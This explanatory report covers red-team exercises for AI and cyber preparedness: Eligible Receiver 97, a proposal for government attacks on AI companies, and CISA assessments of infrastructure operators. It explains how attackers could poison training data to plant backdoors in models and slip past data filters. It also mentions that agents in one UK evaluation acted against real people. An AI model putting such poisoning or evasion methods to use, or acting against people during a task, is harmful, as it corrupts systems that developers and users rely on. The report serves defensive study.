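# Annual red-team exercises for finding cyber-preparedness gaps in frontier AI

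## What these exercises test and what counts as a gap

In a red-team exercise, one group, the red team, plays the attacker with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The exercise has a target, rules, a time limit and a final report. NIST's *red team exercise*, a glossary entry by the US standards agency, adds that the exercise should reflect real-world conditions and assess the organisation as well as its computers. Exercises on AI and cyberattacks use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The attacker may be a person using such a model or the model working alone. Sponsors want to know what these models can do in an attack and where defenders are unprepared. An annual exercise repeats the test every year so that organisers can compare one year with the next.

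Red teaming is far older than AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussia and red pieces the enemy. According to the paper, the US National Security Agency (NSA) brought red teams into computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators acted as intruders against classified systems.

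Several bodies now test AI models or the defences around them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates from 2023 and often gets access to models before their launch. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and evaluated the cyber abilities of the model Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assesses the defences of US government agencies and critical infrastructure. Private firms supply much of the technical skill. The US security company SpecterOps helped UK AISI build a simulated company network, and the AI security firm Irregular worked with UK AISI on how testing budgets affect results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which uses UK AISI's former name, argues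 that only governments can run national-security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

### How a red-team exercise differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically, and is useful for comparing models on known problems. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how benchmarks become less useful when their answers leak into training data or when scores climb so high that they no longer separate better models from worse ones.

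A penetration test is closer to a red-team exercise, and people often confuse the two. NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes assessors trying to defeat a system's security features under specific constraints. They can find out whether the system's weaknesses can be combined to break in. A red team targets the organisation's work as well as its machines. The NIST control text reproduced by ATO Pathways refers to compromising "mission and business functions" and allows for deceiving staff by email or telephone.

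In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through their response to a scripted incident while a facilitator asks questions, as NIST's *tabletop exercise* entry describes it. The exercise involves no actual attack and finds gaps in the plan, such as two managers each assuming that the other has the authority to order a shutdown. Auditors compare an organisation's controls and records with a written standard to find requirements it has not met. They may also ask for a penetration test; LIMSWiki's *Penetration test* cites the payment-card industry's standard, which requires such tests on a regular schedule. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, and it finds whichever individual flaws they happen to look for.

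Terminology in AI is looser than this. The Frontier Model Forum uses "red-team exercise" for security experts probing a model directly to see how it responds to harmful requests and what offensive abilities it has. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI testing bodies, treats "red-team testing" as safeguard testing and leaves it out of the evaluations it covers. So the same phrase can mean breaking into a water company or talking a chatbot out of a refusal, depending on what is being tested.

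### Four things to test

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually with its safeguards switched off. Testers often run it on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for attack and defence tests. The model attacks the network, but only the model is being tested. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to show its full ability through tools, prompts, computing budget and expert help. UK AISI and Irregular found that models succeeded more often with larger budgets of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so failure on a small budget is weak evidence that a model cannot do the task. Success does not measure harm either, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) explicitly excludes evaluations of real-world impact from the term "capability evaluation".

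Safeguards are the refusals, classifiers (programs that flag harmful requests or answers), monitoring and access limits meant to prevent misuse of a model. To test them, the testers leave them all switched on and try to get the model's help anyway. UK AISI does this work alongside its capability evaluations, according to its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

An exercise can also target the developer's own network, staff, training pipeline and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) lists the theft of weights and training data among the risks a red team should consider. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) lists information security at frontier developers as a policy priority separate from model evaluation and general cybersecurity.

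Finally, the exercises test the defenders, the organisations an attacker would hit. Many of them rely on a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches a network for intrusions and responds to them. The exercises check whether the SOC notices an attack, how soon, and how long the organisation needs to get back to work.

A result on any one of these four is weak evidence about the others. In December 2026 UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. It had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range had automated protection on its machines but no security operations centre (SOC) and no incident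 response. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, concluded that the results are no evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team". The test also provided no evidence about OpenAI's own security.

A good result in one exercise does not show that a developer would do well in another. A model's safeguards may withstand every attempt to bypass them, but some are filters in the service around the model, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them. A developer with an impeccable network may still sell a model that helps anyone who asks for help with an attack. And a security operations center that catches a human red team within an hour has not faced an automated attacker, which, as the Frontier Model Forum points out,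 could work continuously and against many targets at once.

A partial exception applies when a model truly cannot carry out some step of an attack, because its safeguards then have nothing to block at that step. But this conclusion requires strong elicitation, and it applies only to the model tested.

Four good results would not show that the whole is safe. Sinha and colleagues note that secure components can be vulnerable in combination, and that careful controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. They also show that the combination is rarely tested. In a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, no cyber red team had exploited an AI component, and no AI red team reported scanning networks or exploiting ordinary software. Some specialists defend the division because they think AI differs in kind from other software and borrowed procedures would stifle a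 young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers use whichever flaw is easiest to exploit, whatever its kind. The reply seems right for the design of an exercise, though separate tests make it easier for organisers to tell which part failed.

### The gap table

A preparedness gap is something an attacker using a frontier model could do that safeguards, developers or defenders would not stop or contain. In an invented example, a red team uses a frontier model to attack a water company, with the consent of the company and the model's developer. The organisers divide the attack into five stages and at each stage record what the model's safeguards did, whether the company noticed, and whether it recovered.

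| Attack stage | Model safeguards | Detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the company | | | Nothing to restore |
| Getting a first foothold | Model refused to write a deceptive email | Mail filter raised an alert | Staff reset the password within an hour |
| Spreading to other machines | | SOC noticed after two hours | Staff isolated the machines |
| Copying customer records | Developer suspended the account | | Once told of the theft, staff warned customers within a day |
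| Shutting down billing | Model refused | Alarm within minutes | |

The five empty cells are the gaps, and they are not equally serious. Nobody's safeguards can do much about a person reading a company's public website, so the company may accept both gaps in that row. The failed recovery of the billing system is more serious because the damage has already been done by then. Where a neighbouring cell is full, another layer still had a chance to catch the same step.

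Filling in such a table requires some artificial arrangements. The organisers would have learned nothing about the SOC if they had stopped at the model's first refusal, so they tested safeguards with everything switched on and then gave the red team an unrestricted model for the rest of the exercise. They also let the red team start each stage afresh after a defeat. A cell must be left empty only if somebody tested the defence and it failed, and marked "not tested" if nobody did. A table for Zero Energy would have "not tested" in every cell of the safeguards and recovery columns. Even a filled cell shows only that a defence held against this red team, because an exercise cannot prove that a defence has no flaws.

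A year later the organisers run the exercise again with a newer model. Three cells change.

| Stage and defence | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a first foothold: model safeguards | Model refused to write a deceptive email | |
| Spreading to other machines: model safeguards | | Classifier blocked the requests |
| Shutting down billing: recovery | | Staff restored billing from backups in six hours |

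The number of gaps has fallen from five to four. The company has repaired its backups and the developer has added a classifier, but the newer model writes the email that its predecessor refused to write, so the mail filter is now the only defence at the point of entry. That gap comes from the change of model rather than from anything at the water company. A total would not show these changes, so the organisers should publish the individual cells. A more capable model might require an extra row for an attack stage that models could not carry out the year before.

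### What the designer has to decide

The comparison between the two years is valid only if the exercises were alike. If the second red team had twice the budget, the new gap at the point of entry might be due to the extra money rather than a change in the model. Every designer makes at least seven choices that affect the result, and a reader needs to know all of them.

- The threat actor to imitate. This can be anyone from a novice to a state-backed group with years of experience. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally do not discuss highly skilled ones, who may be able to do the most harm.

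- The access to give. A red team may start outside the network, or with an employee's password, or with full documentation. In Zero Energy the models started with a network connection and no login for the company's systems, but a mistake in the configuration of a router gave them a better position than UK AISI had intended.

- Safeguards on or off. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test at three points: before they add any safeguards, after they have added them, and as close to release as possible.

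- The budget. It covers time, computing, tools and expert help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, and Help Net Security adds UK AISI's caution that more money, better software around the model or a human guide could all improve on the result.

- The rules of engagement. These are the written terms on what the red team may touch, when it must stop and what legal protection it has. With AI agents they also need technical enforcement. After agents in one of its cyber evaluations acted against real people, UK AISI tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

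- The success criterion. Zero Energy had a single narrow goal, administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. A test of defenders would use other measures, such as the hours until the SOC noticed or until the company was running again.

- Who sees the report. The usual arrangement in cybersecurity is coordinated disclosure: the red team tells whoever can fix the flaw and publishes after a grace period. If the circle is too small, the same flaw survives elsewhere. Sinha and colleagues recount how researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and reported it to the company, which patched it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

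## Eligible Receiver 97 and the proposal to run a similar exercise on AI companies

The US Department of Defense made most of these choices in 1997, when it ran Eligible Receiver 97, its first large-scale exercise in responding to an attack on its computer networks. Although the exercise did not involve AI, Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use it as the model for a programme in which government teams would attack AI companies. They base part of their case on what the exercise achieved.

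### How the exercise worked

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officer in the US military, already directed a series of exercises called Eligible Receiver, which tested how the Defense Department planned and reacted in a crisis. Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, the director of the NSA, proposed making the next one a real cyberattack, as the most dramatic way to test the military's networks. *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (Kaplan, 2016) recounts that Minihan had previously commanded an Air Force centre whose staff kept detecting hackers in military networks, but few senior officers took notice.

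Getting permission took him a year. The Pentagon's general counsel needed convincing that anyone could legally hack into military computers, even for a test. NSA lawyers pointed to a 1990 presidential directive that allowed such tests with the written consent of the Secretary of Defense, and Secretary William Perry signed. The lawyers' one restriction was that the NSA's red team could use only commercially available equipment and software, not its secret tools.

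General John Shalikashvili, the chairman, ordered a "no-notice" exercise, meaning only the people running or monitoring the attack could know about it. The NSA's lawyer, who had to approve each step, learned during the exercise that he was being investigated for espionage because security staff had noticed his odd hours.

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's unclassified briefing *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, the attack on military networks was real, but the organisers simulated the attacks on power and emergency telephone systems in eight cities and on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. They based the simulated attacks on weaknesses that analysts had found in the actual systems using public sources. The priority targets of the real attack were four of the military's major commands, the Defense Logistics Agency and the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the president's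 orders in wartime.

The exercise also had a physical side, which stayed out of public view for two decades. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, used newly declassified documents to show that role-players posing as North Korean special forces seized a ship at sea and that the scenario included hostages at satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii.

### What the red team found

The 25-member red team spent about three and a half months preparing. The organisers had set aside two weeks for the exercise, with an option to extend, but the team needed only four days. It got into the National Military Command Center on the first day, and most of the officers running the center's servers never noticed. Many computers had no password or an obvious one, and one staff member gave a password to a caller claiming to be from the IT department. On most systems the team left only a marker to prove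 that it had been there. On others it altered messages, deleted files and wiped disks, until one officer wrote to his commander, "I don't trust my command-control." Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, later claimed that it had done only about 30% of what it could have.

The Defense Department's response to the attack was worse than its password security. Brigadier General John Campbell, who presented the results, reported that only a few officers had realised an attack was under way, and that they had no guidelines or chain of command to follow. Kaplan found only one effective response in the department, by a technical officer in a Marine unit in the Pacific who saw something odd on a server and disconnected it on his own initiative. The Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing lists little ability to detect attacks, decision-making too slow for the speed of the attack, great difficulty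 identifying who was responsible, and no structure for coordinating the defence. While inside the networks, the red team also found real intruders, whom it traced to French internet addresses.

The restriction to public tools strengthened these findings, because if 25 people with ordinary software could do this in four days, a hostile state with secret tools presumably could too. But if the Pentagon had kept the red team out, it would have learned very little about how it would fare against a better-equipped attacker.

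The exercise's design also neglected policy. Major General Michael Byron complained in *Observation Report* that the organisers had built the scenario around intelligence and tactical responses and had given the Joint Staff's policy planners no explicit role. Only four of them participated extensively. When the planners tried to explain what a strategic attack by a foreign country would mean for policy, others dismissed this as irrelevant to the exercise. Yet Byron thought one of the hardest questions was about policy: when does a series of crimes, which is a matter for the police, become an attack on the country, which is a matter for the military?

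### Did it lead to US Cyber Command?

Banerjee and Aarne write that the findings "directly catalyzed the formation of what would eventually become US Cyber Command". They cite Martelle, who writes that the results "led directly" to it. Banerjee and Aarne's phrase refers to a predecessor of Cyber Command, and there is good evidence that the findings led to that predecessor's formation.

When Campbell had finished presenting the results, Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre asked the assembled officers who was in charge of fixing the problem, and nobody was. In December 1998 the department set up the Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense, which reported to the deputy secretary and had Campbell as its commander. Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999) reports Campbell as saying that the unit grew out of Eligible Receiver, which had shown that no one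 was responsible for defending the department's networks.

In February 1998, eight months after the exercise ended, hackers broke into military systems in an incident that investigators code-named Solar Sunrise. FBI documents described by the National Security Archive, a research organisation that collects declassified records, put the number of compromised defence systems at 11 or more. The timing coincided with military activity in the Gulf, and officials considered a coordinated strategic attack as the worst case. The culprits turned out to be two 16-year-olds in California, possibly with a foreign mentor. The archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) names both the exercise and Solar Sunrise as the events that set the reorganisation in motion. Neither event dictated the form the reorganisation took. Officials also considered giving the job to the Defense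 Information Systems Agency (DISA), which ran the department's networks, or to an existing command. They decided against DISA partly because it had limited influence over the commands.

The task force changed its name and duties twice and came under Strategic Command before Cyber Command absorbed its successor in 2010. In Route Fifty's *Cyber Command grew from 12 years of work* (2010), the task force's former chief of staff, Robert Lamb, says its lessons paved the way for the new command. Concern about cyberattacks was older than the exercise. The Hoover Institution's *US Cyber Command's First Decade* notes that the department had secretly predicted the rise of "information warfare" as early as 1992. U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History* says that exercises like Eligible Receiver dramatically increased existing concerns.

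It is therefore fair to say that the exercise led "directly" to the 1998 task force, provided that Solar Sunrise gets part of the credit, but the word is too strong for the 2010 command. Some of the people who credit the exercise most had a personal stake in it. Campbell presented its results, commanded the unit that came out of it, and later joined the red team's leaders in trying to get the exercise's records declassified. That is no reason to disbelieve him, especially since he was already crediting the exercise in 1999.

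The new unit did not solve every problem. The follow-up in 1997 was fairly quick. According to the after-action slides, the National Security Archive's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, the NSA had passed 80% of its list of vulnerabilities to DISA and expected to finish the rest by August, experts were visiting the affected commands, and the Joint Staff planned to test the fixes in later exercises. Even so, the Solar Sunrise teenagers broke into the department's systems the following February through a well-known flaw in a common operating system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing concluded that the incident confirmed the exercise's findings: the department still had no effective warning system, its intrusion detection was insufficient, the legal issues remained open, and identifying an attacker was as hard as before.

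Identifying attackers stayed hard for much longer. Eighteen years after the exercise, E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* described how investigators had traced intrusions into critical infrastructure to people based in Russia and China but found it much harder to link them to those countries' militaries. A department can quickly create a unit or replace a bad password, but no exercise could have fixed attribution, which depends on evidence that the attacker is trying to hide.

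### The proposal for AI companies

Banerjee and Aarne want to protect what they call AI integrity, meaning that a model is free of secret or unauthorised changes. They distinguish sabotage, which degrades the model, from subversion, which trains it to serve the attacker's interests. In their opening scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers steal the login details of engineers at a leading AI company and learn how it filters its training data. They use this to corrupt a coding model that most American software companies rely on. The AI company finds out nine months later.

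In both the scenario and the proposed exercise, an attacker has to get into the company and then change the model without anyone noticing. (An attacker who only poisons public web pages, hoping the company will train on them, can skip the break-in.) Few people can do both well. Ordinary red teams know how to break into networks but rarely understand machine learning, while specialists in attacking models may lack the skills of an intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne therefore propose that the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense or the intelligence community set up two kinds of exercise.

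Teams from the intelligence community would try to reach an AI company's training data, computing clusters and development systems. Separately, private firms such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits would assume that an attacker already has some level of access, and try to sabotage or subvert a model. The firms would work on isolated computers with a replica of the training process and representative versions of the model, because an attack on an actual training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars in computing.

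A calculation in the same paper shows why training data should be tested separately. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The documents averaged 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens in total. If a filter caught 99.9% of the malicious text, the attacker would have to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is about three in every million tokens of a 100-trillion-token training set. The estimate assumes that 250 documents would also suffice for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment, which nobody has shown. If it is roughly right, a company with an excellent filter could still be vulnerable. On a replica, the organisers know what the attackers planted, so they can count what the filters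 and auditors missed.

In the attacks on training, the attackers would start with full access to the replica, knowledge of its defences and plenty of time, and the organisers would take these advantages away in later rounds. Suppose that in the first round the attackers plant a backdoor that nobody finds, in the second they succeed again without knowing the defences, and in the third they lose most of their access and the defenders catch them. The organisers would then know how much help an attacker needs to beat these defences.

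Banerjee and Aarne also expect the rounds to reveal the minimum defences that a company needs. The organisers would have to vary the defences too, and separately, to tell whether better monitoring or the loss of access had stopped an attack.

The government would classify the results so that adversaries could not use them as instructions, and would share anonymised lessons with the participating companies. One or two large AI companies would volunteer for the pilot, and two or three more could join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for frontier developers that hold federal contracts above a certain value or that the government has designated as critical infrastructure. Anonymising the lessons would offer little protection at first, because if only two companies took part, each would know which lessons came from the other. Although the schedule is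 set out by year, the paper calls only for "periodic" exercises and does not specify how often they would take place.

Although Banerjee and Aarne want to replicate Eligible Receiver, their design differs from it in several ways.

| | Eligible Receiver 97 | Proposed exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the target | The department that ran the exercise | Private companies, at first volunteers |
| Attackers | NSA red team | Intelligence teams and private specialists |
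| Attackers' advantages | Surprise, but public tools only | In attacks on training, nearly everything at first, then less each round |
| Real or simulated | Real for military networks, simulated for power and telephones | Isolated copies for attacks on training, unspecified for company networks |
| Power to order repairs | The department had it | Unspecified |

The proposal would test developers' own security but not what a frontier model can do for an attacker. Organisers could test this too by comparing the intelligence teams' progress with and without a frontier model.

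### Copies and live systems

Banerjee and Aarne admit in a footnote that isolated copies trade some realism for safety, and that they are not confident the copies would be realistic enough. Copies might miss problems like the worst ones Eligible Receiver found, which concerned people. Officers did not notice the attack, staff gave away passwords, and nobody in the hierarchy had the authority to act. A replica of a training process can show whether a filter catches poisoned data, but not whether a tired engineer would look into a strange alert a week before a product launch.

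On the other hand, live attacks do real damage. According to the after-action slides, technicians were still restoring systems after the 1997 exercise had ended, and an AI company could lose far more if a training run went wrong. The organisers of Eligible Receiver accepted the same trade-off when they simulated the attack on power grids. Their habit of leaving a marker suggests a reasonable compromise for AI companies. The intelligence team would break into the live network and leave a harmless marker where it could have changed the training data, and the specialists would use the replica to find out what such a change would have done.

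The organisers would then need to combine the results. If the intelligence team could only read a few training files, but the specialists assume that they can edit any training file, a successful attack on the replica proves little about the company. Separate exercises could preserve the division that Sinha and colleagues found between cyber and AI red teams, unless the organisers give the specialists the same access that the intelligence team gained.

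Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how a red-team exercise could test the poisoning of data at the earliest stage of training, because later training may remove the bad behaviour it causes. A convincing test would have to follow the model through its entire development, and a small replica may not behave like the full-sized model.

### Imitating the most capable states

A weak attacker was enough to embarrass the Pentagon in 1997. A well-run AI company might keep out 25 people with public tools, and the organisers would then need to know how it would fare against a serious intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne describe three levels of attacker, following a framework from the research organisation RAND. The first level includes criminal groups, with around ten experienced people and up to $1 million. The second is a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency, with about 100 people,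 a year and up to $10 million. The third is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, which can have 1,000 people, several years and a budget approaching $1 billion.

No exercise will match the last of these. Even if all 25 members of the 1997 red team worked full-time on their preparations, they put in about seven person-years. A thousand people working for two years would put in 2,000 person-years, more than 250 times as much. Such a state could also recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before the company bought it, and a company is unlikely to permit either in an exercise.

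Using intelligence-community teams narrows the skill gap, but these teams would have reasons to hold back. A secret tool loses its value once a target has recorded it in use, and a company with good monitoring might record it. The 1997 ban on secret tools would probably return in some form.

The better answer is to start the attackers with what a state would have spent years acquiring. An exercise might begin with a stolen password, a cooperative insider or full knowledge of the company's defences, as the early rounds on the replica do. Time and money then matter less. If the company catches attackers who start with these advantages, that is good evidence about its ability to detect and contain intruders, but not about how hard it is to get in. If it fails to catch them, the organisers have found a gap, and how serious it is depends on how likely a state is to gain the same advantages.

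Outsiders can interpret such results only if someone defines what a state-level exercise consists of. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 specialists from industry, government and other fields. Participants ranked specifications for top-tier AI security red-teaming second among all priorities for cost-effectiveness. These specifications would set standards and methods for tests calibrated to a particular adversary, covering both AI systems and their underlying infrastructure. They did not make the top ten for importance, so participants seem to have seen them as a cheap improvement rather than the most urgent one.

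This recommendation calls for some caution because three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers and governments. Irregular also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendation, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The case for a specification does not depend on the ranking. A specification could require any company that claims to have survived a "nation-state" red team to state how many people attacked, for how long, and with what access and tools.

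### Restrictions and repairs

Perry could consent to an attack on every military network because they all belonged to his department. A private company can refuse to take part, or agree only on certain conditions. It might exclude the servers that hold its most valuable model, insist on advance notice, or forbid the attackers to deceive its staff. Each condition is reasonable, since an accident could interrupt a service that millions of people use, but together they could limit the exercise to the parts of the company its managers were already confident about. If the company rents its computers, the owner of the data centre will also have conditions.

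Banerjee and Aarne do not discuss such restrictions. Their pilot phase is partly meant to build trust with developers, and a company that has been through one exercise without an accident may allow more in the next. Compulsory participation in the third year would strengthen the government's position, but only if the rules also specified which systems the attackers may target. In the meantime, the organisers can record every excluded system as "not tested". They can also tell only a few senior people about the exercise, as in 1997, so that the company's SOC has to detect the attack without warning.

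Repairs are the weakest part of the plan. In 1997 the attackers' list of vulnerabilities went to an agency in the same department as the owners of the broken systems. The deputy secretary in charge had come to support the cause, yet Solar Sunrise still followed. This does not prove that anyone ignored the list, since the flaw the teenagers used may not have been on it. Repairs also take staff, and the National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021) points to a report that described a conflict between the department's shrinking technical workforce and its growing task.

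An AI company would receive its list of flaws from outsiders with no authority over its budget. The recommendation includes no deadline for repairs, no repeat test and no penalty, and classification would keep customers and investors from learning that a serious flaw remained unrepaired. The company would still have a reason to act, because a corrupted model would be a commercial disaster. But Banerjee and Aarne argue that market incentives alone are unlikely to produce enough investment in integrity, so they can hardly rely on those incentives here. They have more confidence in the government's power as a customer. If federal contracts can require a company to take part, they can also require it to repair serious flaws by a fixed date and let the same team test it again.

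## CISA's exercises with infrastructure operators and AI companies

CISA's red team breaks into the networks of infrastructure operators who ask for a test, but it can only recommend fixes. A government red team would have the same problem at an AI company. In 2024, CISA also held two tabletop exercises with AI companies on how to respond to an attack on an AI system.

### How a red-team assessment works

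CISA has legal authority to assess an infrastructure operator only if the operator requests it. Some of the operator's employees, called "trusted agents", know about the exercise, choose targets and pass messages between the two sides. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes two phases of an assessment that lasted about three months.

In the first phase, the red team tries to get into the network, stay there unnoticed, and reach the "sensitive business systems" the trusted agents have chosen. In the second phase, it deliberately draws attention by carrying out "measurable events", such as creating a new administrator account or running fake ransomware, which should provoke a response from the staff or their software.

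If defenders miss the quiet first phase, the intruder may simply have been very good, but if they also miss the noisy phase, something is wrong with their monitoring. This happened in 2022 at a large organisation with sites across the United States. According to CISA (2023), the red team got in by sending deceptive emails to staff at two sites, then took over the central server that controls logins. CISA judged the organisation's approach to security mature, but it detected nothing during the assessment, including the team's attempts to trigger a response. A second login check did keep the team out of one sensitive system, and the team ran out of time before it could finish its plan for another.

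Federal agencies may face a harder version called SILENTSHIELD. CISA says the red team simulates a state-backed attack over a long period, without warning the agency, and measures how long an intruder could stay on the network. Afterwards the red team works directly with the agency's staff.

CISA drafts the public report with the assessed organisation and doesn't name it. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) notes that such reports are rare, with the first published in 2023 and few since. It also mentions reports in 2025 that contractors on the red team had lost their jobs. CISA denied laying off the team and said the work continued without interruption, but confirmed that it had ended contracts to save money. The assessments depend on requests, so they aren't an annual exercise, and the published reports cover different organisations.

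### The assessment published in November 2024

*Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, which CISA released on 21 November 2024, describes a red-team exercise against an infrastructure operator. The red team began with no inside knowledge of the organisation. It sent deceptive emails to 13 employees, and one of them ran two malicious programs, but a security product that the team had not known about blocked both. The team then found a backdoor on a public web server and used it to get in. An outsider whom the organisation had invited to look for flaws had probably left it there.

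Within a week the team had spread to several other servers, and after about two weeks it controlled the central server of the Windows network, which gave it access to every connected Windows machine. It also reached a screen that operators used to monitor physical equipment, but did not find a way to take over the equipment. The team stopped exploring the screen because time was short, so a gap table would have to list most of that last stage as "not tested".

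The defenders had some success, with help from the red team. Any criminal could have used the backdoor, so the red team reported it at once, and the organisation's staff started searching for intruders. They took the website offline but left the server running, and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks they removed the team from all but four machines. Eventually the two sides agreed that the defenders would only watch and report, so that the test could continue. The result is much better evidence of how well the staff could hunt for intruders once they knew of a break-in than of whether they would have noticed one by themselves. On the Windows side, where they had no such tip, they largely failed to notice the intrusion.

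CISA counts 13 measurable events in the second phase, though its table lists 12. These are some of them:

| Event | Organisation's response |
|---|---|
| Creating accounts with control of the whole network | Missed, because the alert was off; detected when the team repeated the event |
| Sending out a gigabyte of mock sensitive data | A proxy probably blocked the first attempt; the second succeeded, and staff cut the connection hours later |
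| Using a top-level administrator's account to move between machines | None identified |
| Putting a well-known malicious file on a central server | Software removed the file |
| Locking administrators out of their accounts | Accounts reopened automatically within minutes; no active response |
| Running fake ransomware on workstations | Two of nine users reported it; staff then found every affected machine |

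Most of the successful responses were automatic. CISA observes that the malicious file should have prompted an urgent investigation, since somebody must have put it there. One of the nine users who encountered the ransomware kept closing the program and carried on working.

The red team could not fully see how the organisation responded, and there was no neutral team to record it. "None identified" might therefore mean that an analyst noticed something and never mentioned it. The repeated event is stronger evidence. The team found out why the alert had failed, the organisation switched it on, and the second attempt triggered it, showing that the repair worked for that one gap.

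The exercise also did not show whether the organisation would shut down a critical server during an attack. Defenders noticed strange activity on a server that managed hundreds of other systems, but the trusted agents told them it was the red team, so nobody had to order a shutdown. According to CISA, in a real attack the organisation would have had to shut the server down and accept serious disruption to its business.

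### Two SOCs in August 2026

In August 2026 CISA published a nearly controlled comparison of two organisations that its red team had attacked at the same time with similar techniques. Organisation A provided government services and facilities, and organisation B was a water utility.

At organisation A, the team found a web application with default passwords, used it to send phishing emails from an internal address, and got into four workstations. From there it reached the sensitive systems it was targeting, as well as cloud accounts. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the team also read the security operations centre's emails to check whether anyone had noticed.

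The SOC's software had raised alerts of low and medium severity, but thousands of false alarms, some rated more serious, buried them. Analysts looked at one real alert but could not work out who owned the machine, and dismissed the alert as a false positive. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) adds that the organisation had several SOCs that could not see each other's alerts, and that its analysts had limited authority to act.

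At the water utility, three employees clicked on malicious links. The SOC isolated their workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes, and the red team lost its access. The trusted agents then gave it access to another machine so it could continue as if nobody had caught it. This arrangement is called "assume breach", and the organisers of the invented water-company exercise also allowed it after each defeat.

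With this help the team took over the utility's network too. It found a plain-text password for an account with excessive privileges and got access to every employee's cloud email. The utility's monitoring picked up unusual activity there, but only after the team was in. The team also reached a machine at the edge of the network that controls physical equipment. That machine could not connect to the internet, the SOC quarantined it, and the team never entered the control systems.

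CISA fully compromised both organisations, but reporting only that is misleading. Organisation A lost control of its network to an attacker it never stopped, whereas the utility lost control after its own staff had let the attacker back in. A useful report should also distinguish when software raised an alert, when a person recognised it as an attack, and when the organisation cut the attacker off. The claim that organisation A "detected nothing" needs qualifying because its software did raise an alert, although nobody recognised the attack or stopped it. More detection software would have done little for organisation A and might have added irrelevant alerts.

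The comparison is limited because staff at organisation A received emails from a colleague's system, which are easier to trust, and because two organisations that asked for a test may not resemble those that didn't. But the emails cannot explain why the SOC ignored its alerts. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), from the water sector's security body, credits the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting defenders act fast. It says a bigger budget was not the reason, but gives no figures for either organisation.

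### The findings that recur

eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes that CISA identified no zero-day, meaning a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in either organisation. The red team got by on bad settings, exposed passwords and excessive permissions. Much the same problems turn up in CISA's earlier work:

- Alerts that nobody acts on. In the 2024 report, software blocked the first malicious email attachment or link and raised an alert that no one read. Organisation A had the same trouble on a larger scale.

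- Passwords and keys that an intruder can simply read. The red team found them in the 2024 report and at both organisations in 2026. CISA (2025) also found insecurely stored passwords when it searched another organisation's network for signs of real intruders, of whom it found none.

- Weak barriers inside the network. In the 2024 report, little separated the public-facing servers from the internal ones. The 2025 search found poor separation between office computers and industrial equipment.

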